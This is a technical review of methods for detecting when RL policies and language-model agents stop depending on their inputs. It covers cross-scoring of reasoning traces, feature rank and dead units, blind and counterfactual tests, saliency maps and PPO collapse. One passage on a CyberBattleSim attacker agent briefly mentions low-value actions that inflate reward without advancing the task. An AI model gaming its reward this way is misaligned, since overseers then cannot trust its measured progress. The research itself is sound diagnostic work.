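A language model can produce far too many different texts for anyone to list their probabilities and average them. However, it can compute the probability of one given text after any prompt. Wang and colleagues use this ability to test whether reasoning depends on the prompt. If it does, a reasoning trace should be more probable after the prompt that produced it than after other prompts. Their procedure, in-batch cross-scoring, works as follows:

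1. Take P prompts from the current training batch, with G reasoning traces for each. Their main experiments used 8 prompts and 16 traces per prompt, or 128 traces.
2. Place each trace after each of the P prompts in turn. Without generating anything new, add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the trace's tokens. With 128 traces and 8 prompts, this produces 1,024 scores.
3. For each trace, check whether its own prompt gives the highest score. The share of traces for which it does is the retrieval accuracy.
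4. For each trace, take the score under its own prompt (the matched score) and subtract the logarithm of the trace's average probability over all P prompts (the marginal score). The average difference estimates the input dependence I(X;Z), where X is everything the model has in front of it and Z is the reasoning.

The method takes some extra computation, although Wang and colleagues describe it as needing no additional model or inference pass. Of the 1,024 scores, 896 pair a trace with a prompt that did not produce it, and ordinary training does not need those scores.

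The following made-up example has three prompts and one trace for each. The scores are log-probabilities in nats. The first model is responsive.

| Trace from | Score under prompt 1 | Score under prompt 2 | Score under prompt 3 | Matched minus marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −20 | −26 | −27 | 1.095 |
| Prompt 2 | −25 | −19 | −28 | 1.096 |
| Prompt 3 | −27 | −24 | −21 | 1.048 |

In the first row, the average of e⁻²⁰, e⁻²⁶ and e⁻²⁷ is 0.3345 × e⁻²⁰, whose logarithm is −21.095. Subtracting this from the matched score of −20 gives 1.095. The second model has collapsed into a template.

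| Trace from | Score under prompt 1 | Score under prompt 2 | Score under prompt 3 | Matched minus marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −20.0 | −20.1 | −19.9 | −0.003 |
| Prompt 2 | −19.2 | −19.0 | −19.1 | 0.097 |
| Prompt 3 | −20.9 | −21.1 | −21.0 | −0.003 |

The responsive model has a retrieval accuracy of 3 out of 3 and an estimated input dependence of 1.080 nats. The collapsed model has an accuracy of 1 out of 3, the level expected from guessing, and an estimated input dependence of 0.030 nats. The matched scores in both tables are −20, −19 and −21, so both models have an estimated conditional entropy of 20 nats per trace, and an entropy curve would show no difference between them.

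#### Reading the two numbers

If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, retrieval accuracy falls to about 1/P, where P is the number of prompts. This is 12.5% with 8 prompts and 1.56% with 64. With 8 prompts and 128 independent traces, chance alone typically moves accuracy by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a single reading of 17% is compatible with no dependence on the prompt.

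Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the lead. If every trace scores just 0.1 nats higher under its own prompt than under each of the seven others, accuracy is 100%, but the matched-minus-marginal estimate is only 0.087 nats. Wang and colleagues also count how often the right prompt is among the top 2, 4 or 8, though with 8 prompts the top-8 rate is always 100%.

The matched-minus-marginal estimate has a ceiling, because the average in the marginal score includes the trace's own prompt. If L is the log-probability of a trace under its own prompt, the average probability over P prompts is at least e^L/P, even if the trace is impossible under all the others. The marginal score is therefore at least L − log P, and the difference can't exceed

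L − (L − log P) = log P.

With 8 prompts the ceiling is 2.08 nats (3 bits), the information needed to pick one prompt out of eight. With 64 prompts it is 4.16 nats. The ceiling on the sampling estimate for robots has the same form, with N in place of P, but it matters much less with a thousand observations.

The estimate quickly approaches its ceiling as the lead grows. With 8 prompts, a lead of 6 nats over each of the others already gives 2.06 nats, and a lead of 60 could add only 0.02. The estimate can reveal that reasoning has lost nearly all its dependence on the prompt, but it can't distinguish a model that reasons closely about each problem from one that responds to it only slightly. A model could therefore lose much of its dependence before the estimate fell noticeably.

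The choice of prompts also affects these measurements. If the batch consists of four pairs of identical prompts, no method can tell the members of a pair apart, so even perfectly responsive reasoning would get 50% accuracy on average and at most log 4, or 1.39 nats.

Wang and colleagues also divide scores by the length of the trace to get a per-token estimate. This lowers the ceiling to log P divided by the length. With 8 prompts, the ceiling is 0.010 nats per token for a 200-token trace and 0.021 for a 100-token trace. Traces got shorter during training in all eight environments where Wang and colleagues tracked length. When this happens, the per-token estimate can rise while the dependence of the whole trace stays the same or falls. Retrieval accuracy avoids this problem because it compares scores for the same trace. Another variant divides the estimate by the spread of the marginal scores,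 smoothed over recent batches. The result can change when that spread changes, so this variant is better suited to following a trend than to comparing separate runs.

#### Copied details

A high reading can mislead when a trace merely repeats something from the prompt. Suppose each of eight problems contains a different number, and each trace begins by restating it. If the model gives the number's token a probability of 0.9 after the right prompt and 0.002 after any other, that token alone adds log 450, or 6.1 nats, to the right prompt's lead over each of the others. Retrieval accuracy will be close to 100% and the estimate will reach 2.06 nats, even if the rest of the trace is the same for every problem.

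Scoring only the text after the restatement partly solves the problem. Each token's probability depends on the trace so far as well as on the prompt, and the trace now contains the copied number. A model that uses the number can read it from the trace, so the later text may be about equally likely under every prompt. A low score for that text therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the number. Changing the number in the prompt and generating a new trace would be a better test.

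The scores also leave out the action, because Wang and colleagues define Z as the reasoning text alone. An agent could write the same reasoning every time and still choose suitable actions, or write a relevant analysis and always take the same action. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, logging D for the actions alongside the cross-scores covers both cases.

#### The agent's own earlier text

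In a task with several turns, X includes everything the agent has already written as well as the observations. Suppose an agent picks one of several stock plans at random on its first turn and then repeats it on every turn, whatever it observes. From the second turn on, each trace is much more probable after its own history than after a history that contains a different plan. Cross-scoring would therefore show a strong dependence on the input, although the agent has ignored every observation.

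Wang and colleagues include versions that score only the first turn, before the agent has written anything. These avoid the problem, but they can't detect an agent that reads the opening state and then ignores later observations. The versions that sample from all turns cover later observations but mix them with the agent's own text. A stricter method for later turns would keep the agent's history fixed and swap only the latest observation, which would estimate how much that observation adds to what the history already determines.

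There is moderate evidence that cross-scoring tracks task success. Wang and colleagues compared training runs with different settings and computed each measure's rank correlation with task success. The best cross-scoring measure, which sampled from all turns, reached +0.39, while the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the differences in success unexplained, so an agent with a good cross-scoring result still needs to be tested.

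### Signals inside the network

A network can respond to an observation only if some information about that observation reaches the last hidden layer, whose outputs are called features. For a batch of N observations, the features form a table with N rows and one column per unit. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, this layer had 512 units in the Atari networks and 64 in the robot networks. Three quantities describe the condition of this layer.

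Feature rank is the number of dimensions needed to capture nearly all the variation in the table. It comes from the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, in decreasing order. The rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all the squares) > 0.99.

If the singular values are 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 110.25. The first direction accounts for 90.7% of that total, the first two for 98.9% and the first three for 99.8%, so the rank is 3.

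Other definitions give different numbers. The effective rank, which uses the entropy of the singular values, is 2.4 for the same table. Moalla and colleagues compared five definitions and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99 during training, so the trend is more informative than the number. The formula also doesn't subtract the average features first, so a large component that is the same for every observation can push the rank down to 1 and hide small differences that the policy still uses.

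A low rank doesn't prove that a policy ignores its input. In the lamp game, a single feature that is +1 on red and −1 on green has rank 1 and is enough for a perfect policy. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate low ranks that help a network generalise from ranks so low that it fails to distinguish different states. On Atari, the trouble seemed to begin at single-digit ranks, which they suggest may be related to the number of available actions, which is at least eight.

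A dead unit gives the same output for every observation in a batch. Moalla and colleagues count a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, as dead if it outputs zero for the whole batch. Tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, rarely become exactly constant, so they count as dead when the standard deviation of their output is below 0.001. Moalla and colleagues note that this threshold is arbitrary.

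If every unit in the last hidden layer is dead on a batch, the policy must give the same output for every observation in that batch. A partial count is much weaker evidence, since a 512-unit layer with half its units dead still has 256 that can carry information. In the Atari runs, the region that Moalla and colleagues describe as poor began above 510 dead units.

The pre-activation norm is the overall size of the inputs to the layer's units, before ReLU or tanh acts on them. The size of the outputs is less informative, because a ReLU unit outputs zero whether its input is −0.1 or −50. Moalla and colleagues found that as units died, the norm of the features could stay stable while the pre-activation norm grew sharply. But the pre-activation norm rose in every task they studied, including those where performance held up, so its growth is a reason to check the other measurements but doesn't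 establish a problem by itself.

These quantities take little compute to measure, so they can be logged often. Moalla and colleagues recorded them about a thousand times per run, but measured the network's remaining ability to learn only 41 times, because each of those measurements requires training a copy of the network on new targets.

### Signals that move before reward falls

In one study, entropy and confidence changed first. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, trained attackers in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of computer networks under attack. In one experiment, they tracked a PPO agent for 50 episodes on a network of 500 machines, logging the policy's entropy and its logit margin, a measure of confidence. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, the scores that a policy converts into action probabilities. The top two actions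 are equally likely at a margin of 0, and the first is about 148 times as likely as the second at a margin of 5.

For the first 18 episodes, entropy was high, the margin was close to zero and reward was improving. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell towards zero and the margin rose abruptly. Reward declined only afterwards and did not recover. The table compares this sequence with those in the other two studies.

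| Signal | Study | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation norm of the policy | Moalla and colleagues | Rose throughout training |
| Feature rank of the policy | Moalla and colleagues | Declined during training; where it collapsed, performance collapsed at about the same time |
| Policy variance across states | Moalla and colleagues | Fell together with performance |
| Feature rank of the critic | Moalla and colleagues | Usually fell after performance, but fell before the policy's rank in a game with sparse rewards |
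| Retrieval accuracy | Wang and colleagues | Fell before task success |
| Entropy and logit margin | Goel and colleagues | Changed sharply before reward fell |

Policy variance is the most direct of these measures for a small network, but it gave little warning in the PPO runs. The pre-activation norm changed earliest but was the least specific. Of the direct measures of input dependence in the table, only retrieval accuracy changed before performance did, and the evidence for that comes from language-model agents.

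In the cyber-agent experiment, entropy collapsed before reward fell, which made it an early warning. Goel and colleagues treat the collapse as the cause of the fall, but the order of events is also consistent with a common cause of both. Entropy doesn't always drop when a policy stops responding to its input. It stayed high in the Atari policies that had stopped distinguishing between states, and in language-model agents while their reasoning lost its dependence on the prompt.

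The entropy and margin curves don't show that the cyber agent had become input-insensitive either. Entropy close to zero and a large margin mean that the policy had settled on an action in each state, which is also true of the perfect match in the lamp game. Goel and colleagues also tracked the dominant action of each episode. It changed often at first, then stayed the same for several episodes, and from episode 28 to the end it was always an attempt to connect to a Git service, which stores code. Elsewhere, they give such connections as an example of low-value actions that can inflate reward without advancing an attack.

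This looks like a policy that does the same thing everywhere, but the dominant action comes from averaging the policy's outputs over all the states in an episode, which hides how its actions differ between states. Suppose a policy chooses "left" when a lamp is red and another action otherwise. If the lamp is red 60% of the time, the dominant action is "left" in almost every long episode, even though the policy responds to every lamp. Averaged logits can also misidentify the most common action. If the first of two actions has a logit 10 higher than the second in one state, and the second has a logit 1 higher in four other states, the first action's average logit is 1.2 higher, although the second action has the higher logit in four states out of five.

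Counting the actions the agent took would largely settle whether its policy ignored its observations, because the input dependence of a nearly deterministic policy is close to the entropy of its pooled actions. If nearly all the actions after episode 28 were connections to Git, the policy was close to constant on the states it visited, but if the agent often took other actions, it was still responding to something in its observations.

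## Which tests reveal it in a trained agent?

The most direct way to test a trained agent is to change what it observes and see whether its actions change. Logs alone can be misleading, because actions may match observations by coincidence. The open-loop policy that alternates in time with an alternating lamp looks fully responsive in a log, but it keeps alternating if someone holds the lamp on red.

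A tester can compare a policy's action probabilities or its scores. Action probabilities are more direct evidence, since many of a policy's actions can change without changing its score. If the policy samples its actions, two samples may differ even when it ignores the input, so the tester should compare the probabilities themselves or average over many samples.

### Blanking an input

The crudest test replaces an observation, or one channel of it, with something uninformative, such as zeros or a uniform gray image. If the policy's action probabilities after the replacement match those for each of many real observations, the policy ignores the replaced input in the situations tested.

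A change in actions when an input is blanked does not prove that the policy uses the information in that input. Suppose a policy presses left whether the lamp is red or green, but presses right when the lamp is dark, which never occurred in training. Blanking the lamp changes the policy's action even though the policy ignores the colour. Blank inputs usually lie outside the training distribution, so training never determined how the network should respond to them.

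The choice of blank input can also affect the result. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems. It answered 17.5% correctly with the diagrams, 9.0% with gray canvases in their place and 6.8% with no image at all.

A blind test shows whether a trained model needs the image to answer, but finding out whether the model learned its skill from images requires blind training.

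### Swapping observations between episodes

In a swapping test, the tester replaces the policy's current observation, or one channel of it, with a real one from another episode. Each channel keeps its usual range of values, but the combination may be impossible, such as a camera image of a raised arm with joint readings from a lowered one. A related test for video shuffles the order of the frames.

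If the actions change, the policy uses the channel, though perhaps not correctly. In the lamp game, swapping red for green changes the choices of the perfect-match policy and the reversed policy equally, yet the reversed policy never scores.

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) gives an example of a network that uses an input channel but misinterprets it. A command to a robot can state either the target position of each joint or its offset from the current position. Karim and Chlon trained a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action, on target positions and used it to pick the action that would reach a goal. It picked correctly 53% of the time with target positions, but only 15% when they wrote the same commands as offsets.

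The model had lost no information, because anyone who knows the robot's current position can convert one notation into the other. Training on both notations raised the score from 15% to 40%. A lower score after an input change can therefore mean either that useful information is missing or that it is present in an unfamiliar form. Karim and Chlon distinguish the two by checking whether the original input can be reconstructed from everything the model receives. Checking the commands alone would have wrongly suggested a loss of information.

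A swap can also fail to change anything visible. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) tested whether a world model used the action it received. The test copied the full state of a simulated soft object, applied the recorded action to one copy and an action from another episode to the other, and compared the next images. Of 3,000 image pairs, 41.5% were identical because the differences in how the object's particles moved were too small to show up. In those cases, a model would have been right to predict the same image for both actions. The same problem arises when two swapped observations look alike, so a tester needs to check that they differ in a way that matters.

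Subramanian then looked only at 579 pairs with clearly visible differences. In two training runs, the typical change in the model's prediction was 0.5% and 2.2% of the change in the actual outcome (both measured as squared distances in the model's internal code). As a control, he altered the model's encoding of the current state by an amount matched to the change in outcome. This moved the predictions 190 and 53 times as much as replacing the action did. The model therefore responded to the state but made little use of the action.

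Shifting an observation channel by a known amount shows how strongly a policy depends on that channel. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes a test that adds a constant 10-millimetre error to a robot's position reading. The test compares this run with an error-free run from the same random seed and measures how far the robot's aim shifts, per millimetre of error, when it first closes its gripper. A value near 0 means the reading has little influence on the aim, and a magnitude near 1 means the aim shifts by the full error.

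### Replaying recorded actions

Replaying an agent's actions without observations tests whether the task requires feedback more than whether the policy uses it. In Terpin and D'Andrea's drag experiment, even action sequences from early in training did about as well on average when replayed as they had live, but the agent may well have used its observations to choose those actions.

If replays of the agent's recorded actions fail where the live agent keeps succeeding, the agent is probably adjusting to what it observes. To test the policy itself, one can feed it observations recorded in another episode. If it scores just as well over many episodes as it does with its real observations, it gains nothing from observing the current episode.

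### Comparing with the best constant policy

To interpret an agent's score, one needs to know what an agent could score without using its observations. The simplest baseline is the best constant policy, which always takes the single action with the highest average score. For instance, if the lamp is red 99% of the time, an agent that scores 0.99 may be ignoring it.

Random guessing is often too weak a baseline. In one of Subramanian's tests, a simple classifier predicted which of four quadrants contact occurred in. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but always predicting the most common quadrant in the training data was right 40.1% of the time. A classifier with 35% accuracy would therefore beat random guessing but do worse than a constant prediction.

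In a task with many steps, the best fixed sequence of actions is a fairer baseline. An agent that clearly beats it must be using some input, though the score doesn't show which. If an agent only matches the baseline, it may be ignoring its input or responding to it badly.

### Blind retention

For question answering, Ye and colleagues combine the blind test with a chance baseline in a measure called chance-corrected blind retention:

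blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

This measure is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains when the image is removed. Chance accuracy is the average of 1/k for multiple-choice questions with k options, and zero for free-form questions.

Suppose a model gets 0.50 of four-option questions right with the image and 0.40 without it. Guessing alone would give 0.25, so we subtract that from both scores before taking their ratio, which gives (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.50 − 0.25) = 0.6. The raw ratio, 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, would suggest that the image hardly matters.

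The table shows part of an audit Ye and colleagues did of the 3-billion-parameter model before applying any reinforcement learning of their own. All the benchmarks consist of questions about images.

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
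| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| HallusionBench, as free-form | 0.598 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| HallusionBench, as yes/no | 0.598 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.79 | −0.26 |

BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios, but the model retained far less of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45) than on MathVerse (0.57 to 0.74).

The two HallusionBench rows come from the same answers and differ only in the assumed chance level. That choice matters just as much when some answers are more common than others. In the worked example, if always choosing option B were right 40% of the time, using a chance level of 0.40 would reduce retention from 0.6 to 0.

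The measure also becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance with the image. On one set of multiple-choice questions, a different model scored only 2.6 percentage points above chance, and its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5.

High retention doesn't prove that a model ignores images, because the text alone may be enough to answer the questions. Gemma-3, another vision-language model, kept 73% of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions without the images but scored zero on a task designed to require them. Retention can also be high because individual changes cancel out. If adding the images corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, retention is 1 even though twenty answers changed. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal this.

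### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is a more precise test because only one relevant fact changes. In one of Ye and colleagues' pairs, both images show a plot with eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in one image and (6, −1) in the other, so the correct answers are −1 and 6.

Pair accuracy counts a pair as solved only if both answers are correct:

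pair accuracy = (1/N) Σⱼ Cⱼₐ Cⱼᵦ

N is the number of pairs, and Cⱼₐ and Cⱼᵦ are each 1 if the model answers the corresponding member of pair j correctly and 0 otherwise.

A deterministic model that ignores the image scores zero. Both members of a pair have the same question, so the model gives them the same answer. No answer is correct for both, so at least one of Cⱼₐ and Cⱼᵦ is 0. Their product is therefore 0 for every pair, and so is the average. If each answer were scored separately, the model could score up to 50%.

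The proof holds only if the model's answers are deterministic. A model that ignores the image but picks at random between a pair's two correct answers solves a quarter of the pairs on average, the most that independent guessing can achieve. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by always taking the model's most probable next token.

On 600 pairs where the task was to give the coordinates of a named point, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 45.5% and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 76.8%. Every test without the image scored zero. For a deterministic model, each solved pair shows that the answer depended on the image and that the model read the relevant fact correctly, which a swap test can't establish. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the image, because a model that always misreads it also scores zero. Pairs also test only the facts that vary within them. To catch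 models that react to irrelevant changes, Ye and colleagues built other pairs in which the image changes but the correct answer doesn't.

The same idea works for an agent's memory, as in Galozy's grid world. A policy formed by majority vote scored 1 there, halfway between the scores of the policy that used the clue and the one that ignored it, so such a test can detect partial dependence.

*DeLoop* (2026) reports a looser comparison for a language-model agent that tends to repeat itself. The test varies whether the agent's context records an action it has taken, and measures how often the agent takes that action again. Before training, when the context showed a completed action only as a plan, the agent took it again 73.9% of the time, about as often as it chose the action before it had taken it (73.7%).

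After training, with the full record present, the agent repeated an action 8.3% of the time at points where it had been stuck in a loop. The rate was 36.1% at points where the same action had earlier returned a new result, which made trying again reasonable. This suggests that the agent used the content of the record, but the two kinds of points came from different situations, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

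### What saliency maps can show

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and others blur a region or hide an object and record the effect. A bright region does not prove that the agent understands and uses whatever is there.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement-learning agents. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the state of the game, which, unlike blurring or masking, produces natural images.

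In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall, which had supported the idea that agents learn to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved or mirrored the wall, the highlight did not reliably follow the gap. In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's own character. When they reset the displayed score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, the agent's reward changed by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly suggested that the agent depended on the displayed score, but they didn't indicate which changes to it would hurt performance.

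Saliency maps are also poor evidence for input-insensitivity. A policy that almost always takes one action on red and another on green may hardly respond to a slight change of colour, so a map based on tiny changes can look blank even though the policy depends on the colour. A nearly constant policy can still produce a vivid map if the software rescales the brightness of each map.

Later researchers have tried to make the maps more dependable. A common check, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), randomises the network's layers one after another. The map should change substantially, since a map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that two gradient methods passed this check on an agent that plays Minecraft, but uses their maps only as additional evidence for hypotheses from other experiments.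 *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) systematically measures how an agent's attention patterns develop, rather than examining single images.

These improvements don't establish that a map gives the true reason for an action. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that showing this requires a system whose inner workings are already known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in a form that gradient-based methods can analyse. Their version reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, so researchers can compare a map with the console's known mechanism. But a trained policy's mechanism remains unknown, so a method that works on the console may give misleading results on an agent.

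The more practical solution is to test the map's prediction. *Understanding RL Vision* analyses an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, then edits its weights to blind it to particular hazards. It tests the analysis by checking which hazards make the edited agents fail.

### Probe environments

An agent may fail these tests because its code is faulty or because the task is too hard to learn. Probe environments help to separate the two causes. They are tiny tasks that each isolate one part of the training process, and a correct program should solve them quickly. The idea comes from a blog post by Andy Jones. According to the passage tsvikas quotes in *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, standard practice tasks give at best a noisy indication of whether something is wrong.

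AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the guide to a software library, lists five probes for a single agent:

| Probe | What the agent must learn | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | The only observation has a value of 1 | The value network's loss |
| Observation-dependent reward | The value depends on the observation | The value network's learning |
| Discounted reward | Later rewards count for less | The discounting |
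| Fixed-observation policy | One action is better than another | The policy's loss or updates |
| Observation-dependent policy | The best action depends on the observation | The overall algorithm, batching or settings |

A constant policy can solve the fourth probe but not the fifth. An agent that passes the first four and fails the fifth can learn values and improve its actions, but something prevents it from matching actions to observations. If it passes all five, the code can train a responsive policy at least in a simple case, and the developer can next check the harder task's rewards, exploration or network size. The probes would still miss a fault that appears only in long episodes or large networks.

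AgileRL also provides probes for language models. In one, the prompt is a digit, by default 1, 2 or 3, and the correct responses are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The reward is +1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in the response and −1 otherwise. A model that always answers "2" averages −1/3 when the three prompts are equally common, but a model that always answers "1 2 3" gets the full reward whatever the prompt is. Some of AgileRL's test scripts require an exact match, so that response would fail.

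### Automated fault diagnosis

Automated tools can look for faults while an agent trains. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that monitors rewards, actions, network weights and other signals, and issues warnings with possible causes and remedies. On 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, RLExplorer correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 known faults, but not a wrongly computed discounted reward or a missing activation function. Monitoring increased running time by about 16% on average.

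Fifteen developers also looked for five faults planted in a program. They found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes by hand, then 3.13 in a further 10 minutes with RLExplorer. They always used the tool second, so familiarity with the program may explain part of the improvement. Bouchoucha and colleagues had marked where the faults were. They acknowledge that the tool can raise false alarms, but they could not measure how often.

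The check closest to input-insensitivity looks for action stagnation, which includes more than ten identical actions within an episode. This is a poor test of whether a policy uses its observations, because a perfect agent triggers the warning if the lamp stays red for eleven rounds, while an agent that ignores the lamp and flips a coin usually doesn't. None of the action checks that Bouchoucha and colleagues describe compares the policy's outputs for different observations, but RLExplorer accepts custom checks, so a developer could add one that computes policy variance on a fixed set of saved observations.

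## How does a small policy network come to give the same output in every state?

In the best-documented mechanism, more and more units in the last hidden layer stop responding to the observation, until the output no longer depends on it. Moalla and colleagues tracked this process in PPO agents. They examined why PPO's limit on policy changes fails to prevent it and why the agents don't recover.

### The training runs

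Moalla and colleagues trained agents to play six Atari games and control four simulated robots (an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper). Five of the games are a standard small test set, and the sixth, Gravitar, rarely gives rewards. Training ran for 100 million steps on each game and 5 million on each robot, with five random seeds per setting. For each robot, they trained separate agents with tanh and ReLU units.

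The study mainly varied the number of epochs, which is how many times PPO goes through a batch of experience before collecting a new one. It tested the standard values, 4 for Atari and 10 for the robots, as well as 6 and 8 for Atari and 15 and 20 for the robots. An agent's data change as its policy changes, and extra epochs fit the network more closely to each batch before the next one replaces it. Clipping is meant to keep the policy within a fixed distance of the old one, regardless of the number of epochs.

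| | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation norm of the policy rose | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 configurations |
| Feature rank of the policy declined | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 configurations (4 with ReLU, 3 with tanh) |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 robots |

Q\*bert was the exception among the games, with only one run collapsing, right at the start. In the other games, extra epochs made the pre-activation norm grow faster and the rank fall sooner, which hastened the collapse. Agents on Phoenix and Name This Game also collapsed with the standard 4 epochs when training continued for long enough (200 million steps on Phoenix), so a run of the usual length can end before the failure appears.

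A failing critic is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because the policy and the critic were separate networks and, on Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy collapsed. Moalla and colleagues also reproduced the collapse with scripts adapted from CleanRL, a separate code library, so a bug in their own code is unlikely to be the cause.

### When only the bias is left

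The output layer of an Atari policy computes a score for each action from the features φ(s) of the current state:

scores = Wφ(s) + b.

Here W is a table of weights and b is the bias, a fixed number for each action. If every ReLU unit in the last hidden layer is dead, φ(s) is zero for every state and the scores equal b. In the collapsed Phoenix agents, these scores were nearly equal, which is why entropy was high even though the output did not vary across states.

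A ReLU network in this condition is also very hard to train. The gradient for W is proportional to φ(s), which is zero. The earlier layers get no gradient either, because the dead units have negative inputs and a ReLU unit passes no gradient back when its input is negative. Only b receives a gradient, so training can shift the policy towards whichever action works best on average but can't make it respond to the state. A unit can revive if a new observation gives it a positive input.

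When a tanh unit's inputs grow very large, its output stays close to 1 or −1 for every observation, so it acts as another bias. It still passes back a tiny gradient. The steady growth of the pre-activation norm makes this saturation more likely.

### Why clipping doesn't stop the collapse

PPO applies its limit to each state and action in the batch separately, so the limit doesn't account for updates made on other states, which change the same weights.

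This matters little if an update on one state barely changes the scores in others. An update to the output layer on state x changes the scores in state y in proportion to the dot product of their feature vectors, φ(x)·φ(y), which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. When only one unit is still active, all the feature vectors lie on a single line and almost every update affects every state.

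Moalla and colleagues analyse a simple case with two actions, two states and one surviving feature. Let φ(x) = 1 and φ(y) = 2, and let θ be the difference between the two actions' weights. The probability of the first action in state s is then

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θφ(s))).

At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5 in both states. Suppose the first action has a positive advantage in both states, and the limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. The probability in each state should then stop rising at 0.6.

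1. Updates on either state increase θ. State y reaches 0.6 first, at θ = 0.203, when x is at 0.55.
2. Clipping now switches off the updates on y. The updates on x continue, because its ratio is only 1.10.
3. State x reaches 0.6 at θ = ln 1.5 = 0.405. The odds of the first action in y are now 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so its probability is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The ratio is 1.38.

The probability in y has risen by 0.19 instead of the permitted 0.10, although clipping worked as designed on every sample. A clipped sample produces no gradient, so nothing lowers the probability again. If φ(y) were 3, the probability in y would reach 0.77. If φ(y) were −1, raising the probability in x to 0.6 would lower the probability in y to 0.4, even though the action is good in both states. With two separate features, one active only in x and the other only in y, both probabilities would stop at 0.6.

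The example keeps the features fixed, whereas in a real network they change too, so it proves that clipping can fail but can't be used to estimate by how much. Moalla and colleagues studied this in actual training. They took the 20 periods in each run when probability ratios had fallen furthest below the lower limit, and compared the ratios with the condition of the last hidden layer. They found no clear relationship while the layer was healthy, but the ratios were much further below the limit when nearly all its units were dead or its rank was very low. On the robots, the ratios moved towards zero and infinity before the collapse.

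Moalla and colleagues conclude that poor features weaken the clipping, which allows larger policy changes that damage the features further. They limit this claim mainly to the period around the collapse, and they leave open why the features begin to deteriorate much earlier, while clipping still works.

Other evidence suggests that clipping offers limited protection when an agent's environment keeps changing. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that PPO struggled to maintain its performance when the dynamics of a simulated environment changed gradually. The comparison measured performance, so it doesn't show whether the features had collapsed.

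### Why the agent doesn't recover

A collapsed agent still gathers useful experience. Its moves are nearly random, so it tries every action and sees which ones lead to reward. But its network can no longer learn from this experience.

Moalla and colleagues measured this problem as capacity loss:

1. Copy the policy network at some point in training.
2. Let a second network with random weights play the game, and record its observations and action probabilities.
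3. Train the copy to reproduce those probabilities, with a fixed number of updates.
4. Measure the remaining error, which is the capacity loss.

Capacity loss is the network's error in fitting a target unrelated to the game's rewards, so a rise means the network has become harder to train in general. The policy's capacity loss was already rising before the collapse, when it increased sharply. Meanwhile, the gain PPO achieved in its objective on each batch shrank towards zero.

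The test used a fixed number of updates, so it cannot rule out that longer training would reduce the error. But the agents typically stayed collapsed for the rest of their runs.

### Three attempts at prevention

#### Proximal Feature Optimization

The most successful remedy limits how fast the features change. Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) adds a penalty to the PPO objective:

average of ‖h(s) − h_old(s)‖².

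Here h(s) stands for the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, and h_old(s) for their values in the policy that collected the batch. The penalty uses pre-activations because a dead unit's output is stuck at zero and passes back no gradient, but its pre-activation can still change. A second version also penalises changes in the earlier layers.

Moalla and colleagues tested PFO on Phoenix and Name This Game, with 15 runs per version on each game. With PFO, the pre-activation norm fell, fewer units died, feature rank rose and the probability ratios stayed closer to their limits. Performance did not collapse on either game. They tuned the strength of the penalty only by choosing a suitable power of ten.

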